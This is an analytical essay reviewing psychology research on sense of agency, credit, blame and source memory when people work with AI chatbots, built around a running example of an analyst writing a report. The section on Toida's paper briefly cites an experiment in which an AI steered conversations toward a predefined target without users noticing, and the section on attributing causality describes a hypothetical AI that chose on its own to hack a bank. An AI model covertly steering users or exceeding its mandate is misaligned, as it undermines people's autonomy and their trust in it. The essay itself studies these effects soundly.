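Automation need not reduce the sense of control if people keep acting throughout. In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada's *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021), participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. If p is the level of automation, this amounts to:

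cursor position = p × target position + (1 − p) × joystick position

At 90% automation, a joystick movement that would normally shift the cursor by 10 pixels shifted it by only one.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated their control higher with 33% automation than with none. In the second, another 30 people gave ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% that did not differ significantly from those for full manual control, even though at 90% they had only a tenth of their normal influence over the cursor. Their ratings fell below the manual level only at 95% and 100%.

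Both accounts help explain this. The participants were trying to follow the target, so the cursor went roughly where they expected, and it reached the goal more often. They would have had to steer off target on purpose to discover how little influence they had. The assistance may not need to be hidden to have this effect, since Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance increased people's sense of control even though they knew about it.

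An analyst who types while an assistant smooths her sentences is somewhat like the joystick users. If she asks for a whole draft and waits, she is more like the people in the flight simulator. This loose comparison suggests that she would overrate her part more when she is typing, although the machine may be doing less then.

### Giving orders to a person or a computer

People who prompt a chatbot don't perform the action themselves, so experiments with partners are more relevant. *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Obhi and Hall in which two people rested a finger on the same space bar. One started the press, the other joined in, and a tone followed. Both showed binding, but only the one who started the press reported being responsible for the tone.

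Obhi and Hall then replaced one person with a computer. According to Limerick and colleagues, participants no longer showed binding, even on trials where they knew they had caused the tone, though they still judged that they had caused it. A later study, *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, reports a similar contrast, with binding reflecting these factors in human pairs but not in human-computer pairs. How people see the machine may matter too. In *Observed non-humanoid Robot Actions Induce Vicarious Agency When Perceived as Social Actors*, participants showed signs of agency for a robot's actions only if they had first played a social game with it.

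Pfister and colleagues studied people who give orders. A leader pressed a key to produce a tone, which signalled a follower to press another key. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both the interval before the tone and the interval between the tone and the follower's press. Pfister and colleagues concluded that people feel agency for what they prompt others to do. In a second experiment, the follower's press produced its own outcome, and neither person showed binding between the press and that outcome.

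Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the follower with a computer. In their first experiment, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then announced a direction, and a square moved that way. The 35 participants in the analysis showed binding between their key press and the beep but not between the beep and the voice, and they overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement.

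Didion and colleagues designed a simple game for the second experiment because the beep was an odd intermediary and the square's movement had no consequences. A ghost-like character could move left or right, gaining ten points on one side and losing ten on the other. In the specific condition, participants pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and the character moved. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.

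Didion and colleagues adjusted the time estimates for the length of each interval. On average, the 47 participants underestimated the interval between the key press and the voice by 41.9 ms. They overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement by 30.6 ms, which was not quite significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). Whether the command was specific made no difference to the timing.

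Participants also rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the character to move, and specific commands did affect these ratings. Participants mostly gave themselves a large part in the movement when they had chosen the direction, and a small part when the computer had chosen it, even if they had gained points.

These judgements were sensible. In both conditions the character moved only if the participant pressed a key, but only a specific command determined which way it moved. In the clinic report, "build the argument around rents" determines more of the result than "suggest an argument", and the experiment gives some reason to expect that the analyst would notice the difference.

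Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, and that designers should therefore encourage users to reflect on their responsibility. The timing data are weaker evidence than they appear that people felt no agency over the outcome. Participants estimated the time between the computer's voice and the character's movement, both events on the computer's side, rather than the time between their own key press and the movement. A lack of binding between the voice and the movement does not rule out a feeling of having caused the movement.

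The adjustment for length is another reason for caution. The researchers used regression residuals, the part of each error that the length of the interval does not explain. Over all the data used to fit a regression, residuals average zero, so if some intervals come out as too short, others must come out as too long. The difference of about 73 ms between the two intervals is therefore more informative than either figure alone. (In the first experiment, the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern.)

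### The case against binding

All these inferences about feelings assume that binding reflects agency. Critics argue that it reflects perceived causation, or just good predictions about when things will happen.

NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a crucial test in virtual reality, which removed the intention to move and kept everything else. In one condition, volunteers kept still but saw a virtual hand press a button and felt the touch. The researchers found evidence that binding did not depend on the intention to move.

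Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared three kinds of first event whose timing was about equally predictable. Participants pressed a key themselves, let an experimenter push their finger down on it, or observed an outside event. A tone followed in one experiment and a light in the other, after 150, 450 or 750 ms (450 ms on average). The table gives the paper's average estimates for the 43 people in each experiment.

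| First event | Estimated interval before a tone | Estimated interval before a light |
|---|---|---|
| Participant presses the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
| Experimenter pushes the participant's finger | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| Outside event | 336 ms | 274 ms |

People judged the interval to be shorter after a key press than after an outside event, but whether they had pressed the key voluntarily made little difference. Kong and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They treated a value above 3 as substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it. For the difference between voluntary and pushed presses, the Bayes factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is substantial evidence against a difference.

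These values depend on the size of effect one expects. Kong and colleagues based their expectation on an earlier study that found effects of up to 122.5 ms, so a much smaller effect of intention could still exist. They cite an experiment by Buehner that is consistent with this, in which binding weakened but did not disappear when a machine pressed the key. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a review, also notes that where researchers did find an effect of intention, it was rather small.

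If intention has only a small effect, a study that compares voluntary actions with outside events will mostly measure something else. Didion and colleagues compared a first interval that began with a key press with a second that began with a voice. Berberian and colleagues made a similar comparison at the highest level of automation, where participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own press. This objection applies less to their three lower levels, because each ended with the same button press.

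Binding may not depend on the comparator's predictions either. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found no difference in binding whether or not people could predict from their movements which effect would follow. Individual results are also erratic. Saad, Musolino and Hemmer report in *Intentional binding* that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome. Even if binding reflects agency on average, one person's score is weak evidence of how that person felt.

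A further objection is that binding may show how closely people connect an action with its outcome, but not whether they regard the choice behind the action as their own. Toida (2026) makes this point in *Forced Yet Free* through forcing, the techniques that magicians use to steer a spectator's choice. For example, a magician may place one card where it is easiest to reach. A spectator who compares the cards and takes that one feels free and really has chosen it, although the magician made that choice more likely.

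Toida's paper is theoretical and proposes no way to measure authorship of a choice, but it cites an experiment by Wen and others (2026) in which an AI steered conversations towards a predefined target while participants still reported relatively high agency. The same could happen to the clinic analyst if the chatbot lists three explanations for the vacancies and puts rents first. She chooses rents and types the instruction herself, so measuring the link between her key press and the resulting paragraph would miss the chatbot's influence on her choice.

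### What remains without binding

Without binding as evidence, there is little reason to believe that people lack a feeling of agency when their partner is a computer, or that the feeling ends with the computer's first response. The split between feeling and judgement may still be real, but these experiments would no longer demonstrate it, because they would have measured only the judgement. Sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive self-caused events as less intense, is not an easy replacement for binding. Wen and colleagues consider it unsuitable when the effect may come more than 200 ms after the action.

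In the ratings, which do not depend on binding, people claim less agency when a system visibly takes over steps and more when a specific command determines the result. People can also report feeling fully in control of a cursor that barely responds to them, and slightly in control of arms that are not theirs. Any link between a weaker sense of agency and weaker error monitoring needs support from other measures.

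If binding reflects perceived causation, the timing data may still show that people in the flight simulator perceived a weaker connection between the button and the outcome as the system did more of the work. That would be a finding about how people perceive causes, and a modest one, since the study had 13 participants.

These tasks differ a lot from writing a report with a language model. The participants pressed a key or moved a joystick, usually saw one result within about two seconds, and could easily tell what counted as success. The analyst exchanges long messages over twenty turns, and each reply contains dozens of claims that she could not have predicted word for word. The comparator account hardly applies to such a reply. Wegner's conditions fit better, because she can have a general thought about rents before she reads a detailed paragraph about them, but the instructions in the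 borrowed-arms experiments described each movement exactly. The researchers also collected ratings during the session or straight afterwards, whereas the analyst signs off the report a week later.

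## How collaborators and onlookers divide credit and blame

When the analyst signs off the clinic report, her director may ask how much of it is her own work. If the report is wrong, councillors will ask who is to blame. People have time to think about such questions, so their answers depend less on how it felt to type a sentence and more on what they remember, what they think is fair and what they want others to believe.

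The analyst can remember that the chatbot proposed the argument about rents and still think the chatbot deserves no credit for it. So researchers who only ask people to assign credit or blame cannot tell whether the answers reflect a misattribution or a value judgement.

### Claims that add up to more than 100%

John Lennon once claimed to have written about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney claimed 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses the dispute to illustrate overclaiming, in which the members of a group claim shares that add up to more than 100%.

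In 1979, the psychologists Ross and Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to household activities such as shopping and child care. According to Schroeder, each couple's two estimates added up to 103% on average. Spouses were just as likely to overestimate their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which suggests they were not simply trying to look good. The bias is egocentric. People notice and remember their own efforts more easily than their partner's, whether the result is good or bad.

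Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and shed blame for failure. After a success, self-serving bias and egocentric memory both lead people to claim a large share of the credit. After a failure, someone with an egocentric memory still claims a large share of the responsibility, while someone protecting their reputation claims a small one. If the clinic report misled the council, an analyst with an egocentric memory would exaggerate her part in the mistake, while one protecting her reputation would blame the chatbot.

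Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found in two field studies and two experiments that overclaiming grows with the size of the group (*Many hands make overlooked work*). In the most controlled of these, they randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible for one minute, then estimated their share of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. These figures include the half of the teams whose members estimated everyone else's share first. In the six-person teams that didn't do this, the total was 123%.

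Individual errors can be small even when a group's claims total well over 100%. In the teams whose claims totaled 123%, the average member claimed about 20% instead of 17%. In the married couples, the average spouse claimed 51.5% instead of 50%.

Larger totals come from less controlled studies. When 1,962 online panellists recalled groups they had belonged to, the estimated totals were 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. People may more readily recall groups in which they did a lot, which would raise both figures. In study groups of MBA students, the total exceeded 140% when a group had eight or more members. Students claimed less if they first listed the other members' names, even without estimating those members' shares. This supports the egocentric explanation, because listing names draws attention to other people without reminding anyone that shares should add up to 100%.

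A person and a chatbot are a group of two, so the effect of group size gives little reason to expect a large error. Researchers also can't detect overclaiming by adding the person's claims to the chatbot's, because the chatbot has no memory of its efforts. They need a separate measure of contribution, such as the CoTrace analysis that led ten trip planners to lower their ratings of their own execution.

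### Managers who overrate their effect

Someone who directs a chatbot and reviews its drafts may resemble a manager more than a fellow worker. Schroeder describes experiments in which teams searched for words in a puzzle. Some had a manager, whom the researchers told to "leverage the team's synergies and coordinate work flow", for example by shouting encouragement. Others had an observer who only watched.

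Afterwards, participants estimated how many words their team had found and how many it would have found without them. Comparing managed teams with observed ones gives a rough check on these estimates. In three experiments, managers believed that their teams would have done significantly worse without them, although managed teams found about as many words as observed ones. Team members mostly agreed about what the workers had contributed, and all of the overclaiming in managed teams came from the managers.

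In one experiment, researchers secretly asked some managers to harm their teams, for example by calling out words that weren't in the puzzle. These managers overestimated the damage they did as much as the other managers overestimated their help. Vanity doesn't easily explain this, but it would make sense if managers judged their effect by how hard they had tried. Managers' claims were more accurate when they could help find words themselves.

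These managers worked with people rather than AI, and only for as long as a puzzle took. Still, the experiments suggest that the analyst would judge her effect more accurately if she corrected a vacancy rate herself than if she told the chatbot to "be careful with the figures". She would remember giving that instruction but might have no evidence that it changed anything.

### Less credit for an AI co-author

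He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to compare how they credit human and AI partners. Participants imagined writing a text at work with either a colleague (78 participants) or an AI system (77). They read descriptions of what the partner did, such as correcting the spelling or writing half the paragraphs, and chose who should receive authorship. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the participant is sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is sole author).

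| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into a text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote the full text when asked | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text unasked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

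Participants usually gave the AI less credit than they gave a colleague for the same contribution, typically by about half a step on the scale. But they gave it more credit for ideas and other content than for changes of form, and more when it wrote more.

Participants' reasons for giving the AI less credit were partly about values. Some said that a person has to answer for the text, or that writing takes human effort. One thought that attribution exists to decide who gets paid, and machines are not paid. Other reasons were about contribution. One participant gave the human author slightly more weight because using an AI involves writing prompts and choosing models. This fits the last two rows of the table, where the AI received significantly less credit than a colleague for a complete text only if the participant had asked for it.

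These findings show that an author with a full record of the collaboration may still leave the AI off the title page. They don't show that people misjudge what an AI contributes, because He and colleagues told participants exactly what it had done. But when the AI is left off, anyone who reads the list of authors as a record of who wrote what will underestimate its contribution.

### Ownership and authorship come apart

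People may not credit an AI even when they don't regard the text as their own. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, on personal writing such as postcards. The texts were generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. Participants did not feel that they owned or had authored the AI-generated texts, yet they often did not declare the AI as author. Adapting the texts to participants' personal style did not change this effect. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

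The second study compared the AI with supposedly human ghostwriters. Participants were more likely to regard the human ghostwriters as owners, and the gap between ownership and declared authorship was larger for the human ghostwriters than for the AI. So participants also failed to credit human ghostwriters. They knew they hadn't written the texts and chose not to say so, at a time when there were few rules on crediting AI. He and colleagues report that 43% of participants in one of the studies, and 62% in the other, thought disclosing AI involvement should be mandatory.

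People can also feel strong ownership of a task when they know they depended on the AI. In an August 2026 survey, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like theirs and 63% for the other.

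People often delegated tasks they could easily do and cared little about, such as routine emails and formatting, but they used AI for some personal projects because they lacked a skill. Two respondents had long wanted to publish illustrated books but couldn't draw, and the AI produced the pictures they had in mind. They claimed the vision as their own but didn't deny needing the AI. If their answers are right, they felt strong ownership of the work while accurately judging how much they had depended on AI.

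The numbers are tentative because only 52 people completed the survey and they chose their own examples. Wei and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, social media and university channels, and many were heavy users of AI. But some of their comments are relevant to oversight. One respondent wrote of a task they did not consider their own work that they had been "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Another did not understand much of the code an AI had written, would not call it their own work and did not "even feel responsible for it". In that case, the lack of ownership correctly indicated that the person could not vouch for the work.

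### Do creative professionals underestimate the AI?

*Who's driving?*, by Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, sets out to show that creative professionals do misjudge who did what. It uses interviews published in December 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI interviewer asked 125 writers, designers, musicians and other creative professionals how they work with AI. Many described extensive use and then insisted that they were fully in charge. The researchers suspected self-deception. They excluded five interviews that didn't fit, then tested the idea in three ways.

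For the first test, a program broke the interviews into short combinations of subject, verb and object. The researchers labelled frequent combinations as human or AI agency, so that "I make decision" counted as human and "I use AI" as AI. The AI's share of a passage was:

AI share = AI-labelled combinations / (AI-labelled + human-labelled combinations)

A passage that contains "I use AI" three times and "I make decision" once would give the AI a 75% share. The AI's share was high when people described how AI fitted into their process and low when they said who drove the creative decisions.

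This contrast doesn't show that anyone was deceived, because the interviewer had asked about AI in the first passage and about decisions in the second, and people tend to use the words of the question. A designer who uses AI every day and makes every decision herself would produce the same pattern. The labelling adds to the problem because it credits the AI when someone says "I use AI", which describes a human action. The same rule would credit a brush with painting when someone says "I use a brush". Vintar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule imposes a binary view and that their 134 labelled combinations cover only a small part of any interview.

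The second test replaced the hand count with embeddings, which represent phrases as lists of numbers so a computer can measure their similarity. The researchers compared each phrase with an average "human" phrase and an average "AI" phrase. The passages differed in the same direction as in the hand count, but this method has the same problem with the interviewer's questions. It may also treat "I use pencil" and "I use AI" as similar because they share most of their words.

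The third test is the most informative because people read whole descriptions. Nine experienced professionals read interviews from their own or a related field and rated the AI's part in the work, without seeing the passage in which interviewees said who was in charge. On average, they rated the AI's contribution to developing the ideas at 32 out of 100 and its share of authorship at 24. If these averages are about right, people did most of the creative work, and "I drive the creative process" was often a fair summary.

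Averages can hide individual errors. The judge gave the AI an authorship score of at least 40 in a quarter of the interviews. In one interview the researchers highlight, a photo editor claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, while the judge gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship. A client had asked for red tape and an embroidered heart on a picture of a dress, and the editor had adjusted prompts until the software produced them. The AI did most of the execution, but it is much less clear that it supplied 90% of the ideas.

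The judges also had trouble separating fact from value. The design judge gave the AI no authorship, on the grounds that an AI cannot legally be an author. Each field had only one judge, so differences between fields may just be differences between judges. And because the judges relied on the interviewees' own descriptions, they couldn't detect contributions that an interviewee had forgotten.

Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results "weakly support" the idea that creative professionals underestimate AI. Even that conclusion seems too strong for the two text-based tests, which would give similar results if everyone had perfect self-knowledge. The researchers would have needed records of the work itself to show underestimation.

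### More responsibility for a person with an AI partner

Onlookers often have no record of the work either. They learn that a team made a mistake and have to divide the responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, put 1,801 people in this position in four experiments. Participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a team with either a second employee or an AI system. An internal investigation then blamed the team for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, without identifying which member had caused it.

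Participants divided responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100. The table gives the average share of the first team member, who was always human.

| Experiment | Person judged | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | The participant | 41 | 48 |
| 2: falsified client data | An employee | 51 | 65 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 48 | 59 |
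| 4: discrimination | The participant | 45 | 56 |
| 4: discrimination | An employee called Jo | 55 | 64 |

(For the falsified data, the paper gives the average with an AI partner as 64.59 in one place and 65.59 in another.)

People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the team, where self-serving bias should have led them to blame the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the effect overrides that bias. But participants in the fourth experiment still gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo, with either kind of partner, so the two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

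In the second experiment, people also agreed less when the partner was an AI, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI partner and 11 to 15 with a human one. People seem to have had little reason to distinguish two unnamed employees, so they mostly stayed near the middle, but they had varied opinions when the team included an AI.

The researchers attribute this difference to people seeing an AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, participants rated how autonomous the two team members were, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. This is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy right after dividing the responsibility, on similar sliders, and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

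*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* provides better evidence because it directly varied the AI's autonomy in stories about bank hacking. When the person told the AI to hack and it obeyed, participants rated the person's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the person only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the AI more, rating it at 74 and the person at 50. If this result carries over to offices, the extra blame placed on the human should shrink, or even reverse, as AI systems choose more of their own methods.

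In the same paper, when the story included the AI's developer, participants held the developer highly responsible for the harm and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. This exposes a limitation of the loan experiments, whose sliders offered only two parties. Participants who wanted to blame the bank or the software company could not do so, and some may have blamed the human instead.

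Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer because the story gives no reason to prefer either party. That is a reasonable guess about who caused the error but a debatable moral judgement, since a loan officer who could have questioned the system may be more responsible than the system, even if the system made the mistake. The experiments measured only responsibility, so they don't show that anyone overestimated the human's contribution. They also used imagined cases from a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses.

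The effect is much smaller if the AI only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly or generously. On a scale where 50 means equal responsibility, a human who advised selfishness scored 38 and an AI scored 36. For generous advice, the scores were 37.5 and 35. Participants therefore gave human advisers slightly more responsibility than AI advisers for both selfish and generous behavior. Despite this difference in stated responsibility, they didn't punish selfish decision-makers any less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

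### More credit than blame for driving assistants

Studies of driving compare having an AI's help with not having it, rather than comparing an AI with a human partner. In the first study of *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants rated how responsible a driver and an AI assistant were when the assistant was either active or inactive. The table shows how the ratings changed when the assistant was active.

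| Outcome | Driver's rating | Assistant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 points | +47 points |
| No crash | −43 points | +137 points |

When the assistant was active, participants assigned it more responsibility than when it was inactive, and the increase was almost three times as large for a safe outcome as for a crash. The driver also lost more responsibility for the safe outcome than for the crash. From the driver's perspective, this is the reverse of self-serving bias, because the driver gives up more credit than blame. However, these changes depend on the starting point. If participants already held an inactive assistant partly responsible for a crash, perhaps because it should have intervened, switching it on could add less.

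The result is consistent with the survey of knowledge workers, who gave AI less credit than people, because an AI can receive much more credit than an idle machine and still less than a person. The survey compared AI with a colleague who did the same work, whereas the active assistant was compared with a device that did nothing. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that respondents praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones, but it found no such gap between human and AI advisers.

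### Operators who absorb the blame

If onlookers readily blame the human beside a machine, they may blame someone who could do little about the outcome. After analysing several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone": someone who bears responsibility for an action despite having had limited control over the system that produced it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

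A moral crumple zone requires a mismatch between the blame a person receives and the control they had, so a harsh value judgement alone is not enough. An investigator has to establish what the operator could have seen and done. The dairy operator who obeyed a false signal is a doubtful case, because a call to the shift manager would have revealed that the signal was false.

The loan experiments fit Elish's idea but do not test it, because participants never learned how much control the employee had. Accident cases provide that detail, but researchers choose striking ones, so the cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. An experiment could tell participants exactly what the operator controlled and vary the amount of control. If blame stayed high as control fell towards zero, that would be good evidence of a crumple zone.

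### When a signature counts as proof of checking

Suppose the council treats every signed report as checked. None of these researchers studied sign-offs, but their findings suggest several ways the council could go wrong.

Egocentric memory would make the checking look more complete than it was. If five colleagues divided up the clinic report's 100 claims, each might check 16 different claims but remember checking 20, about the same exaggeration as in the large handgrip teams. The council would add up their answers and conclude that they had covered the whole report, although nobody had checked 20 of the claims. A single signer could make a larger error if, like the managers in the word searches, she assumed that her effort had made a difference. She might remember telling the chatbot to verify its sources and count that as verification.

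The low credit that people give to AI causes a different problem, because it can arise even when the signer makes no mistake. The analyst's signature would look the same on a report she wrote and on one she merely requested, so the council couldn't direct extra checks to the second, whatever effect an authorship label might have on how readers search for errors. Reminding the analyst of the chatbot's part wouldn't help if she already remembers it but doesn't think it deserves a mention. The council would do better to ask which passages the chatbot drafted than who the author is.

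People's sense of ownership over work they sign doesn't reliably show whether they can judge it. An analyst might proudly sign a statistical model she could not have built, because the question and purpose were hers. That is harmless if she can recognise a bad model, as an art critic can judge a painting without being able to paint. Wei and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Routine reports may carry the opposite risk. She could find the errors but might not care enough to look.

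After a failure, investigators can see from the signature whom to blame. If they hold the analyst more responsible because her partner was an AI, they may retrain her and leave the chatbot unchanged, so its part of the next report would probably contain just as many errors. But people who expect to be blamed might check more carefully before they sign. Nyilasy and colleagues call the shift of responsibility towards humans an intriguing positive side effect of using AI, though they measured what people said after an imagined failure, not how carefully anyone checked beforehand.

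The council could also draw the wrong conclusion from good results. Suppose the analyst corrects the chatbot's mistakes in ten reports, and all ten turn out well. If her managers react like the participants in the driving study, they will give the chatbot much of the credit. They may then decide that its reports need less checking and give her less time for it, and her signature on the reports would not show the change.

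## Forgetting which parts were the machine's and misjudging one's own ability

If the analyst wants to tell her director exactly what the chatbot did, she has to remember it. After a week she may know the clinic report's content well but have poor source memory, the memory of where an idea or text came from. The finished report may also have changed how good she thinks she is at such work, and so how much checking she thinks the next report needs.

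### How people infer where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, the dominant theory in this field, people infer where a memory came from by its qualities. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists sensory detail, time and place, emotion, and traces of the mental work that produced the content. For example, the analyst has good reason to think she wrote a sentence if she remembers struggling with it, and she can credit the chatbot if she remembers watching the sentence appear in the chat window.

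When such traces are faint, people rely on rougher signs, such as how familiar a thought seems or how easily it comes to mind. The classic failure is unconscious plagiarism, in which someone mistakes another person's idea for their own. Psychologists have observed it in group brainstorming and recall. Zindulka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out sentences from the experimenter, and later misattributed large proportions of the material.

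People usually recognise things they produced themselves better than things they only read. But producing something can make its source harder to remember if it closely resembles someone else's material. This is a problem for the analyst because the chatbot's suggestions fit her report and she can edit them at once. When she rewords a paragraph, her memory of the chatbot's work comes to include some of her own effort.

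### A source test after one week

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory in 184 adults from the US and the UK. In the first session, each participant gave five ideas, each one to three keywords long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for half the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

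When participants used the chatbot, they could paste its words into the answer box and delete some of them, but they could not type there, so the sentences that counted as AI-assisted consisted of the chatbot's words. The labels for ideas are less certain, because a participant could have typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back the chatbot's version.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

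| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

These estimates come from a statistical model and look better than the raw results. Across all 40 sentences, participants correctly identified the source of the idea 66% of the time and the source of the sentence 73% of the time. Part of the difference may be because the raw figures count a sentence as wrong if the participant didn't recognise it.

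Participants did worst on chatbot ideas that they had written up themselves. They claimed about 62% of these as their own, which is worse than chance. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that developing an idea makes it feel self-generated, which fits the source monitoring framework.

Another explanation is possible because participants saw the finished sentence but not the original keywords. If they couldn't remember where an idea came from, they may have assumed that it came from whoever wrote the sentence. That assumption is right when one party did both steps and wrong in mixed workflows, so it would produce much of this pattern even if memory were equally poor in every workflow. The data offer some support for this explanation. Participants' answers about an idea and its sentence were so closely linked that a joint statistical model could not reproduce the link, and the researchers had to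 analyse the two separately.

The researchers advise people who rely on memory to keep each piece of work either entirely their own or entirely AI-assisted. This advice might work even if it only makes people's guesses more accurate, but it would be hard to follow in a twenty-turn conversation.

The experiment also had no human partner for comparison. It shows that people forget which ideas came from a chatbot, but they might forget which ideas came from a colleague just as often.

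### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who has forgotten a source can still name it correctly by luck. To separate luck from memory, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that describes each answer as the result of a few hidden steps. The person either recognises the sentence or doesn't. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability s. If they don't remember the source, they guess "AI" with probability β and "me" with probability 1 − β. For recognised items, this gives:

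P(right about a chatbot item) = s + (1 − s) × β

P(right about one's own item) = s + (1 − s) × (1 − β)

For ideas, the probability of remembering the source (s) was 0.39, and the probability of guessing "AI" when the source was forgotten (β) was 0.43. Out of 100 recognised chatbot ideas, participants would remember the source of 39. Of the other 61, they would correctly guess "AI" for about 26 and claim about 35 as their own. Out of 100 recognised ideas of their own, they would credit about 26 to the chatbot.

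For sentences, s was 0.62, perhaps because participants could see the actual wording. β was 0.60, so in the model, people lean towards "AI" when guessing who wrote a sentence and towards "me" when guessing who had an idea.

The leaning towards "me" for ideas also appears in the results table. Averaged over the workflows, participants claimed about 42% of the chatbot's ideas and credited the chatbot with about 22% of their own. The leaning towards "AI" for sentences does not appear there, since participants misattributed about 15% of their own sentences and 15% of the chatbot's. The model's β also covers sentences that participants had never seen but thought they remembered. They may have credited many of those to the chatbot, which would raise β regardless of how they attributed the sentences they had worked on.

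The model has two other limitations. It gives each person one value of s for all ideas, whatever the workflow, so it can't show whether mixed workflows weakened memory or only led people to guess wrong. It also counts a source as remembered if the person reliably works it out another way. Most participants (58%) said that features such as tone, grammar and length could help them identify the source. The researchers reply that people asked to spot AI-generated text usually do little better than chance, whereas these participants were right about most sentences. But recognising one's own style may be easier than spotting AI text among strangers' writing.

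### What the direction of the errors means for checking

An overseer who checks only the chatbot's work skips whatever she mistakes for her own and wastes time checking her own work that she attributes to the chatbot. In the earlier example, the chatbot wrote 70 of the clinic report's 100 claims, and 10% of those were wrong. If the analyst pasted in its sentences and forgot their source as often as participants did on average, she would mistake about 11 of the 70 for her own and miss about one of the seven expected errors. If she put the chatbot's claims into her own sentences and mistook 62% of them for her own, she would skip about 44 claims and miss more than four errors.

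The participants' ideas were broad suggestions rather than vacancy rates, so these numbers only illustrate how much the outcome could depend on the way she worked. They suggest that rewriting a passage without verifying it might be worse for later checking than pasting it in unchanged.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. If the analyst mistakes ten of the chatbot's passages for her own and ten of her own for the chatbot's, she can correctly tell her director how much the chatbot wrote while being wrong about who wrote 20 passages. This is another reason not to rely on percentages when deciding what to check.

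Participants also claimed to remember working on 39% of the unseen sentences about familiar problems and 18% of those about unfamiliar ones. The familiar-topic sentences contained distinctive invented names, which should have made them easier to reject. If the chatbot adds a sentence during a late revision of the clinic report, the analyst might believe she has already dealt with it.

The analyst has better reason to trust a strong impression that she wrote a sentence than a strong impression that she thought of its argument. When participants had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, they were right about whose idea it was only 38% of the time, but their confidence averaged 80 out of 100. They were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When they judged who had written a sentence, their confidence was 6 to 11 points higher for correct answers, depending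 on the workflow.
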